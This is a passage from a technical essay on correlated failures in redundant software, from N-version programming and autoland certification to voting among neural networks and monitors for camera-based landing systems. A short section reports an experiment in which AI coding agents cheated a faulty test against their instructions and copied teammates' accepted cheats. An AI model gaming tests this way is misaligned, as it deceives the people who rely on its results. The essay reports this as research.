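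Mark Joseph, another former student, objected to counting a case as a system failure when the programs gave different wrong answers, because a voter would detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has failed. In an autoland system, differing and matching wrong answers fall under different probability limits. The autopilot disconnects with a warning if the answers differ, which must be extremely remote, but keeps flying without a warning if they match, which must be extremely improbable.

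Knight and Leveson claimed only that the programs' failures were not independent for the problem they had set, and the evidence for that is overwhelming. The size of the benefit from voting is much less certain to be the same for other software, because the programs were short and written by students. Professionals might make fewer mistakes, but the student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the same mistakes as others.

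### Easy inputs and hard ones

The programs may fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a model:

1. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a specification. For each input *x*, let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on it. This is the input's difficulty.
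2. The average of θ over all the inputs that occur in service is *p*, the failure probability of a typical program.
3. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both their programs fail on a given input is θ(x)².
4. The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

joint failure = p² + variance of θ

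The first term is what independence would give. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is rarely true. Programs therefore tend to fail together even if their developers have never communicated.

Take a landing program that handles 99.9% of situations almost perfectly. The other 0.1% are so awkward that half of all teams get each one wrong. Then *p* is 0.001 × 0.5, or 5 in 10,000, and *p*² is one in four million. But the chance that two programs both fail is:

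0.001 × 0.5² = 0.00025, or 2.5 in 10,000

This is about 1,000 times *p*². A second program halves the failure rate, whereas independence would have cut it by a factor of 2,000.

In this example, a majority vote among three programs fails exactly as often as one program, because each awkward input has a 50% chance of defeating at least two of the three. If 60% of teams got those inputs wrong, the vote would fail on 65% of them, compared with 60% for one program.

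Eckhardt and Lee's own, less extreme example assumed an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and that no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail. Getting below one failure in a billion would take five voting programs if the programs failed independently, but took 17 under their model.

Littlewood and colleagues describe how to reduce the overlap by requiring the teams to use different languages, tools or algorithms, so that the inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for another. A covariance then replaces the variance in the formula. It describes how far the two kinds of difficulty rise and fall together, and it can be negative. But measuring it for a new pair of programs requires a great deal of testing.

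Manufacturers have disagreed about whether diverse software is worth the effort. Airbus used it in the flight controls of the A320, A330 and A340, although their certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the software teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers, which help to catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

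Butler and Finelli explain why testing several programs together can mislead engineers when the test shows no joint failures. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. The engineers might then assume the programs fail independently and calculate a joint failure rate of about 3 in ten billion per hour, more than 300 times too low.

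Cost used to be another objection, because three programs cost about three times as much to write as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions of one specification. Writing 17 versions is now affordable, but adding versions doesn't make the difficult inputs any easier to handle.

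### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a way around the problem. Channel A is complex and presumably contains faults, so engineers claim only that it fails rarely. Channel B is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it might plausibly contain no faults at all. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (2017), state the resulting limit:

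chance of system failure ≤ (chance that A fails) × (chance that B is not perfect)

If A fails on one landing in 10,000, and B has a one in 1,000 chance of containing any fault that matters, the system fails on no more than one landing in ten million. Testing A to the one in 10,000 standard takes only 30,000 landings without a failure.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because the second, the probability that channel B has a fault, does not depend on the input. An awkward landing can make both programs more likely to fail, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but it cannot change whether B has a fault. The result is cautious because it assumes that a faulty B fails every time A does.

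The engineers' judgements of the two channels can still be partly dependent. If both channels share a mistaken assumption about the aircraft, for example, both estimates may be too low. The figure of one in 1,000 is also difficult to justify from past experience alone. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, doing so would take 998 similar programs, all of them perfect.

Mathematical proof may provide better support. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought no real program was yet small and well understood enough for a proof to give practically complete assurance. Proof techniques have since improved greatly. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification. The code had about 8,700 lines, far more than a simple landing monitor might need.

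A proof shows only that a program does what its specification requires. The automatic throttle at Amsterdam responded to the false height as its designers had intended, so a proof would have confirmed that it met its specification.

In an automatic landing, channel B could be a program that compares the aircraft's position with fixed limits and commands a go-around if the aircraft strays outside them. This suits a fail-passive system, for which the safe state is to stop landing. It is less useful to a fail-operational system in the last few feet before touchdown, when finishing the landing is often safest but requires a much more complicated program.

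### Stable designs and long service

Airliners have an excellent safety record, even though nobody could have demonstrated it in advance by testing. The sociologist John Downer tries to explain this in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He argues that every test and calculation depends on judgements about which differences between the test and the real world matter. Engineers make these judgements well, but not well enough to rule out an unforeseen problem to one part in a billion. Downer attributes the reliability of airliners mainly to designs that change slowly, fly in large numbers and improve after each accident, and he thinks people wrongly credit the calculations with what engineers learned from aircraft in service.

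Littlewood and Strigini had described a similar route to high reliability, which is to make small changes to a trusted design and leave each in use long enough to gather convincing statistics. They warned that this approach is less dependable for software, because a small change can introduce a new fault.

The history of autoland partly supports Downer. The Trident gained approval for lower visibilities over seven years of landings, and Concorde's system was developed from the VC10's. But the 3/n limit applies to service experience too. The world's airliners make about 35 million flights a year, averaging perhaps two hours each, so they would take over 40 years to fly 3 billion hours.

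Certification engineers can answer part of this critique well. They do not claim a failure probability for software, and they base their figures for physical failures on real records. The calculation is useful even when nobody believes the final figure, because it reveals weak points such as a monitor that goes untested for 500 hours. The rule against single failures applies whatever the calculated probability. Manufacturers must also report faults found in service, and regulators can order corrections. An analysis of FAA records cited by Littlewood and colleagues gives a tentative idea of the results. Among avionics systems whose software had failed seriously enough to prompt such an order, estimated failure rates ranged from one in a million to one in 100 million per hour.

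This reply shows that the process is sensible, but it does not answer Downer's main point. If confidence in a new airliner comes largely from its resemblance to earlier ones, somebody has to judge which changes are small. Boeing's 737 MAX revised an aircraft that had been in service for half a century. Its new software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

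## Whether learned models fail independently

A neural network is a program trained by adjusting millions of numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Suppose an aircraft carries three such networks, and each estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the runway centreline. If their answers are 2, 3 and 40 feet, the system steers by the middle value, 3 feet. This looks like the voting in a Boeing 777, with trained networks in place of written rules.

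*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes N-version programming for AI systems in general. Developers would train models with different architectures (the layout of a network's calculations), or train one architecture on different subsets of the data, and use the majority vote as the output.

### How rarely two models may fail together

To support a safety claim with a vote among learned models, engineers need to know how often each model fails, how often two fail together, and when two outputs count as different.

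The individual failure rate is the easiest to establish. Three models lose their majority when any two fail, so if each fails independently on a fraction *p* of landings, the chance of losing the majority on a landing is about 3*p*². To keep this chance to one in ten million, *p* must be no more than about 1 in 5,500. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate for one model requires about 16,500 representative landings without a failure, which is practical in a simulator.

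Measuring the joint failure rate directly would take 30 million landings, so engineers would have to argue that the models fail independently. That argument is reasonable for electronic lanes, which wear out separately, but the failures of trained models are more like design faults.

Suppose two models each fail on a fraction *p* of landings, and the correlation between their failures is ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one model's failures tell you nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always fail together. Then:

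both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The second term is the variance in difficulty from Eckhardt and Lee's model, written another way. If each model fails on one landing in 10,000, the result depends almost entirely on ρ:

| Correlation between failures | Landings on which both models fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.001 | 1 in 9 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
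| 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 |

The correlation between the two models' failures has to be slightly below 0.001 to meet the Air Registration Board's target of one in ten million. If the correlation is 0.5, adding the second model only halves the failure rate.

### When two answers count as different

A monitor can compare two elevator commands by subtracting one from the other. The outputs of an object detector, which draws boxes around the things it finds in an image, are harder to compare. To judge whether two boxes mark the same object, the usual method is to divide the area they share by the total area they cover. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, counted two boxes as a match if this ratio was at least 0.5. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half their width have a ratio of one third, so they would count as different objects.

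The designer must also choose a voting rule. The system can keep every object any model reports, only those at least half the models report, or only those all of them report. Nagao and Machida scored these rules by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed objects and false detections. With the same five models and images, the score was 0.56 under each of the first two rules and 0.41 when all five models had to agree.

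Text is even harder to compare, because two instructions can use different words and mean the same thing, or differ only by the word "not" and mean the opposite. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compares language models only on multiple-choice questions, because existing measures of similarity between free texts are too sensitive to style and syntax.

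A designer could ask another language model to judge whether two answers agree or are correct, but the judge may share the faults of the models it is judging. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found that all of them gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, explain that this can happen because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as right. The VC10's comparator was simple enough for engineers to analyse every important way it could fail, whereas a language model in its place would be as complicated as the channels it was checking.

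Open-ended plans may have no sensible middle value. If one model's plan goes left around a thunderstorm and another's goes right, both may be safe, but their average goes through the storm. Three models may also produce three different but acceptable plans, which leaves no majority even though no model has failed. Voting step by step could combine the beginning of one plan with the end of another. A network with a narrow numerical output, such as a distance from the centreline, is therefore the closest match to the triplex arrangement.

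### Several detectors, cameras and lasers

Nagao and Machida tested two ways of adding diversity in a driving simulator, using 2,000 images from each camera. In one, a single detection model processed images from up to five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. In the other, up to five different models processed images from the central camera.

One model with one camera was correct about 81% of the time, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. With five cameras, the model was wrong on every view in 9.7% of cases, and with five models, all of them were wrong in 4.4%. No voting rule can correct those cases, because no vote is right.

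The errors were far from independent. The individual error rates of the first two models, YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, add up to 37%. Two independent models with that total would both be wrong at most 3.4% of the time, but these two were both wrong 9.6% of the time. For pairs within the YOLO family, the figure was about 15%. The lowest figure, 7%, came from a pair that included the model with the lowest individual score of the original five, so pairing a model with the next most accurate one does not necessarily minimize shared errors.

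Models that use different kinds of sensor might fail more independently, because the sensors measure different things. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and needs no daylight. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one detector that used only cameras and another that used only LiDAR on recorded street scenes containing 187,544 labelled objects, and noted which objects each one found. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

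| Distance from the car | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

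These rates are high partly because they cover single moments, whereas a moving car gets many chances to see the same object. They also include distant or partly hidden objects, and objects that a detector found but put in the wrong place. The pattern of failures is more informative than the absolute rates. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses, so distance makes detection harder for both sensors at once. But distance does not explain all of the overlap, because within each distance band the two detectors still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

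Adding the camera cuts misses within 10 metres from 15.6% to 5.2% if the system accepts a detection from either sensor. But even the correlation of 0.16 in that band is more than 100 times the 0.001 allowed in the landing example.

Different sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of software that freezes or delays the data before the system combines it. Assuming that sensors fail independently is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera and a radar keeps measuring range, but much less so when both signals pass through the same faulty software. Wear or a slight shift in a sensor's position can combine with bad weather to produce errors that look like ordinary clutter, which a detector designed for single faults may miss.

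### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

The largest studies of shared error concern language models, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of them answered the same questions. Kim and colleagues used data from two leaderboards, one on which 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions and another on which 71 models answered 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

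When two models on the smaller leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, their answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the difference arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but those options would still mislead a vote. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

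Kim and colleagues' figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail. This matters because matching wrong answers trigger no warning. The figure does not measure how often the two models fail together.

Goel and colleagues measured similarity with a score that allows for accuracy, since two models that are both right 90% of the time will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. In simplified form:

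similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models with 90% accuracy fail independently, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their chance agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, and they fail together on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. The full score also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly.

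Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after controlling for company and architecture. If this trend continues, replacing three models with more accurate ones would reduce each model's failure rate but make the remaining failures more likely to coincide.

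Newer evidence from programming does not show this trend. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and compared which tests each program failed. The stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones, perhaps because they avoided the simple errors that weaker models share. The two kinds of study may not conflict, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a program can fail in many ways. In both, models from different developers still shared far more errors than they would if they failed independently.

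Running one model several times adds even less diversity. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models that process images had to follow tangled paths and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, although very many wrong sequences were possible.

### Where the shared errors come from

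If the people who label images for a runway detector always mark the start of the paving, even on runways whose landing threshold is painted further along, every network trained on those labels will learn to aim short, whatever its architecture. The labels act as a specification, and an error in them spreads like an error in a written requirement. Language models from different companies learn from largely the same public internet. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that companies build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks, so having different vendors is weak evidence that two models fail independently. Engineers would have to measure how correlated the failures are, and measure again each time a vendor updated its model.

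Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture raised the rate of matching errors by about 8 percentage points on the larger leaderboard, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. Both effects are small compared with the rate of about 40% for pairs that shared neither. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 models that answer questions about images and found that the correlation between their results averaged 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 between families. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a checker from a different family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to complement than one from the same family. A second stage helped most where the measured overlap in errors was smallest, regardless of family.

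Models can fail together on hard inputs. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of about 12,000. A few of those questions may have had a wrong answer in the key, but the models often agreed on the same wrong option more than chance would explain. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs' failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs. This is a bad sign for landing systems, whose safety depends on how they perform in rare conditions. A correlation measured on everyday images could understate the correlation in blowing snow.

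An attacker can construct a hard input deliberately. Tiny changes to an image's pixels can make a network misclassify it, and researchers have known since 2013 that an image altered to fool one network often fools others, including networks trained on different examples. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one model and use it against another. Using different sensors makes this harder but does not rule it out. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes 3D-printed objects whose shape caused the detectors for both sensors to miss them. Failures caused by attacks also have no natural rate, because an attacker who finds a weakness can use it on every landing.

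Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models share no fault. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 60% chance, their errors will match exactly whether or not it happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions, but part of that correlation comes from the unpredictability of the events.

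### Agents that read one another's work

All these comparisons involve models working separately. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, often work in teams and build on each other's results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how this affects cheating. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests wrongly rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and an honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

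In the initial experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents often cheated even after seeing cheats marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated.

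Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one set of teams, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this number to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the original cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. The percentages therefore would not carry over to a landing system, but the mechanism could. If the second of three networks receives the first one's estimate before producing its own, the two estimates may match because the first influenced the second. Conventional autopilot computers exchange their results for comparison, but each normally calculates its own command first. Agents that read a shared record lack that separation, and testing each agent alone will not reveal the resulting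 correlation.

### What voting improves

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. In a million tests of 48 programs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting can still improve reliability when failures are correlated.

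But the average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three, taking a majority vote, failed only 131 times. That threefold improvement is worth having when an extra program costs little to produce. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been fewer than one failure per group. About two thirds of the 17,296 groups never failed at all, but a team that picked one of these would need to test it on new cases, because it would have chosen the group for its results on the old ones.

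Other studies found smaller gains. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, combining five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That proportion was 24% when all five programs came from the same model. In Bugaud's study, a weighted vote of 17 models answered 86.7% of questions correctly on the main benchmark, against 86.3% for the best single model. Bugaud calculated that the models' errors were so correlated that the 17 were worth about three independent voters.

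A simpler formula shows why adding models soon stops helping. If *n* voters have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters

However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ. At the 0.53 that Bugaud measured between families, the limit is just under two.

Voting can even lower accuracy if weak models outvote a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so combining models could work better if there is a way to tell which model to trust. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) makes a similar case from 500 everyday calculations, on which the correlation between five models' results ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. Their weaknesses only partly overlapped, so a well-chosen combination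 could beat any one of them.

The individual failure rates are also far too high for automatic landing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 leading models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The average fell to 86% when answers had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

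A failure rate of 2% to 4% is 200,000 to 400,000 times the Board's limit. The comparison is harsh because these are general-purpose models, and the questions were drawn from those that at least one model had already failed. A network trained only to find runways should do far better at that task. But even if their failures were perfectly independent, three models that each failed 3% of the time would lose their majority about once in 370 attempts.

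The same results offer some support for voting. If its errors fell at random, a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time would give four right answers in a row 85% to 92% of the time. The five best models' consistency scores were close to that, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Their errors were therefore spread thinly over many groups of questions, with no group that they always got wrong. Asking again, or in a slightly different way, could correct many such errors.

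Models that disagree can also serve as a fail-passive pair. If two networks place the runway centreline 30 feet apart, the crew should go around, whichever network is right. This is less demanding than finishing the landing, but it brings back the problem of nuisance disconnects. Nagao and Machida's five detectors were all right in 63% of cases and all wrong in 4.4%, so they disagreed in about a third. A system that stopped at every disagreement would stop far more often than EASA's limit of one approach in 1,000 allows. Two runway detectors should disagree much less often, because a runway is a larger and more predictable target than a distant pedestrian.

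## Monitors and fallbacks around a learned landing system

Because learned models share many errors, engineers usually propose checking a landing network with something other than a second network. Typically, the network guides the aircraft while a simpler program accepts or rejects each output. If it rejects one, a conventional autopilot takes over or the aircraft goes around. Researchers have built parts of this arrangement for networks that find a runway in camera images, the closest learned counterpart to the radio-guided systems that airlines use.

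### From a camera image to a position

A camera-based landing system typically works in five steps:

1. A forward-facing camera photographs the scene ahead.
2. A runway finder cuts out a small window containing the runway.
3. A neural network estimates where the runway's four corners lie in that window.
4. A conventional program looks up the surveyed positions of the corners. It then calculates where the camera must be, and which way it must point, for them to appear in those places.
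5. The autopilot steers from the calculated position.

A vision-based landing system needs no transmitters on the ground, so there is no radio beam for other aircraft to distort. But a distant runway covers few pixels. If a runway 4 kilometres away is 10 pixels wide and the network measures it as 11, the estimated distance based on width alone would be about 3.6 kilometres. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that errors of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path.

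The network had a median error of 1.9 pixels and a mean error of 4.4 pixels on about 47,000 test images. The mean is much higher because a minority of images, many with the runway hidden or partly out of the frame, produced very large errors, and a safety case depends mainly on those images.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) shows a network placing the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. A network can also find the wrong runway, and neither fault is a matter of precision. Airports with parallel runways supplied 64% of the images in the 2026 dataset, and a picture of two runways does not show which one the crew intends to use. To mark the intended runway, the researchers painted a coloured square in the corner of such images, red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for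 the centre. In service, the crew's selection would supply this information, and a wrong selection could lead to a very accurate approach to the wrong runway.

A four-corner system also could not replace autoland in fog. In a visibility of 200 metres, the far corners of a 2,500-metre runway stay out of sight for the whole approach. The near corners are out of the camera's view by the time the aircraft crosses the start of the runway, at about 50 feet, so the flare would need other markings or sensors.

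### The network, the checker and the fallback

The arrangement resembles a fail-passive autopilot, in which a comparison monitor disconnects two lanes that disagree.

| Part | Fail-passive autopilot | Learned landing system |
|---|---|---|
| In control | A lane that follows the radio beam | A network that works from camera images |
| Check | A second lane calculates the same command | A program tests whether the output is physically possible, or agrees with another sensor |
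| Threshold | Fixed, based on the noise in healthy lanes | May vary with the uncertainty the network attaches to each output |
| Errors that pass | Those the lanes share | Those that still describe a possible position |
| After a rejection | The pilot goes around or lands by hand | The pilot, a conventional autopilot or an automatic go-around takes over |
| Evidence for failure rates | Component records | Tests on images |

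The varying threshold has no equivalent in the older design, where a drifting receiver cannot change the monitor's limit. If a network estimates a corner's position with a standard deviation of 30 pixels, an error of 60 pixels is only two standard deviations and may pass the monitor. The designer therefore needs a separate limit on the uncertainty.

The fallback determines whether the system can be fail-operational. If the fallback is a go-around, the system is at best fail-passive, but the aircraft can climb away using its attitude, airspeed and height, without having to locate the runway. To be fail-operational, the system would need a fallback that can finish the landing by itself. An autopilot using the instrument landing system could do that, but an airport with a good enough radio beam has less need for the camera. The camera might then be more useful as a check on the beam. At Munich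 in 2011, when the 777 followed a distorted beam off the runway, visibility was 2,000 metres.

### A consistency check from satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and correct its clock. With more than four, it has measurements to spare, and if one of them is badly wrong, no single position fits them all. Receivers check for this mismatch to detect faults, a method called *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM). Valentin and colleagues adapted it to runway corners. Four corners give eight measurements, one horizontal and one vertical per corner. The camera's position and attitude have six unknowns, which leaves two measurements to spare.

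The check works as follows:

1. For each measurement, the network outputs a value and a standard deviation, σ. Training penalizes errors that are large compared with σ, and also penalizes a large σ.
2. A program finds the position and attitude that fit the eight measurements best.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear from there, and subtracts the network's values.
4. It divides each difference by its σ, squares the results and adds them up.
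5. If the total exceeds a threshold, it rejects the image.

If the errors are Gaussian and σ is right, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The chance that it exceeds *x* on a good image is then:

e^(−x/2)

A threshold of 13.8 would reject one good image in 1,000. The networks in the experiment processed at least 30 images a second, so this threshold could cause a false alarm every half minute. A practical system would have to wait for several rejections in a row, like the timer in a fail-passive monitor, and would therefore respond more slowly.

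The researchers trained three networks on about 10,000 images from LARD, a public collection of runway approaches, and validated them on another 1,261. The networks located the corners with an average error of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. The standard deviations were slightly too small, and the researchers suggested widening them by about 20% for safety-critical use. Without that correction, the same threshold would reject about one good image in 120.

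To test the check, the researchers shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the calculation, which made the network's estimates wrong by that amount. The totals for these simulated faults were clearly separate from those for the original images, which shows that the method works on a large, simple fault. The researchers did not measure how often it would miss the network's own errors. They also cut out the image windows using the known position of the runway, so the results exclude failures of the runway finder.

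The check also misses errors that look like a change in the aircraft's position or attitude. To a first approximation, the eight measurements can go wrong in eight independent ways, and six of these look exactly like such a change. For example, if all four corners shift together, they still form a plausible view of the runway from another position. The researchers note that the check cannot detect the fault when the corner errors are perfectly correlated. The check would also accept a parallel runway of the same size. Measuring attitude independently with inertial sensors would reduce the unknowns from six to three and leave five redundant measurements, but the check would still accept a false shift in position that fitted the image.

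The experiment does not support any estimate of the failure probability for a landing. Even if its 1,261 images had been independent landings with real faults, and the check had caught every fault, the 3/n rule would show only that the check misses fewer than about one fault in 420.

### How good the checker has to be

Suppose the network gives a dangerously wrong position on one landing in 1,000, and any error that the checker misses is fatal. To meet the Air Registration Board's target of one in ten million, the share of errors that the checker misses can be at most:

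0.0000001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

This assumes that the fallback always works. If one rejected approach in 20,000 ended in a fatal go-around, the checker could miss only one error in 20,000. A network this unreliable would also cause a rejection on about one landing in 1,000. If these rejections happened below the decision height, they would use up EASA's whole allowance for a fail-passive system, leaving none for false alarms.

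Multiplying the network's dangerous-error rate by the checker's miss rate is always valid if the miss rate is the one for *the network's own errors*. That rate is hard to measure. To show a miss rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the checker would have to catch all of about 30,000 dangerous errors. A network that makes one such error per 1,000 landings would need 30 million landings to produce that many, the same number needed to test the system as a whole.

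Engineers can collect errors faster by creating them artificially, as Valentin and colleagues did. The measured miss rate then applies in service only if the artificial errors are as hard to detect as real ones.

Multiplying the network's failure rate by the checker's, measured separately over ordinary landings, gives the rate at which both fail only if their failures are independent. The same difficult conditions, such as low sun on a wet runway, may cause both to fail, as can happen with separately written programs.

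A checker simple enough to be possibly perfect would avoid this problem, but it would have to catch every dangerous error. The four-corner check accepts some dangerous errors even when it is programmed correctly.

### Checkers that have to find the runway

If a network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, the checker can detect this only if it has information about where the runway is. A checker that gets this information from the same image needs its own runway detector, which has to cope with the same glare, snow and worn paint. A second network would probably share many of the first one's errors. A simpler program would be easier to analyse but would probably find the runway less reliably, since if it were more reliable, the designers could use it to land the aircraft instead of the network.

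Information from another sensor is more promising. In the earlier example, the network made the runway 10% too wide, so the calculated distance to it was about 9% too short. On a 3-degree path, the calculated height would also be about 9% too low, an error of about 60 feet at 4 kilometres. A radio altimeter could reveal this error if the system had a map of the terrain. The altimeter would not reveal an approach to a parallel taxiway at the same height, but satellite navigation could.

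A checker can catch a mistake like that without being accurate enough to land the aircraft. But a checker with a tolerance of 20 metres would accept a sideways error of 15 metres. On a runway 45 metres wide, that error would leave an airliner whose outer wheels are 5 metres from its own centreline with 2.5 metres to spare on one side. Catching such an error requires a checker nearly as accurate as the landing system. If the two depend on the same runway database, a surveying mistake would also affect both.

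### Looking inside the network

EASA's guidance covers monitoring a network's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation. Valentin and colleagues (2026) addressed the internal representation with *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its output.

The researchers trained a network on LARDv2, whose images come from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. The network divides each image into small patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers found 512 recurring patterns in these numbers and could closely reproduce the description of any patch by combining eight of them.

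They then compared how often each pattern appeared in images from the four sources. Runway edges and markings should appear in all four, whereas a colour tint or a simulator's artificial texture may appear in only one. The researchers labelled the half of the patterns whose frequency varied least between sources "content" and the other half "style".

Content patterns accounted for 82% of the weight in the network's final calculation. The abstract's description of this as "almost all" overstates the result, because the other 18% depends on patterns tied more closely to particular image sources. The measure also failed to distinguish a better network from a worse one. A version without pretraining scored 80%, although its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9. If all four sources had mostly clear skies, a pattern that depended on clear skies would also count as content.

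The researchers also built a monitor that rejects an image if it contains too few useful patterns. The monitor used only 34 of the 512 patterns. They tested it on images with the runway in view and images with all four runway corners outside the frame. Given one image of each kind, it would rate the one with the runway higher 96% of the time.

That is a good score for a research classifier but far from a miss rate of one in 10,000. Suppose the monitor's ratings of good and bad images follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that rejected one good image in 1,000 would then accept about 73% of the bad ones. A threshold that accepted only one bad image in 10,000 would reject about 89% of the good ones. Combining many images would help, but much less if the same conditions affected all of them.

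A missing runway is also easier to detect than a misplaced corner. Because the monitor uses the network's own internal patterns, it may accept a taxiway that produces the same patterns as a runway. The work does not support a failure probability, but it offers a different kind of evidence. It could show a certification reviewer that a network with good test results depends on the texture of a simulator.

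### From a safety target to a miss rate per image

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works out from the safety target how well a network must perform. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots also watch for the sign, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure, and the safety analysis allows two misses in 10,000 taxi operations.

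The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign if seven or more images fail. If each image fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is:

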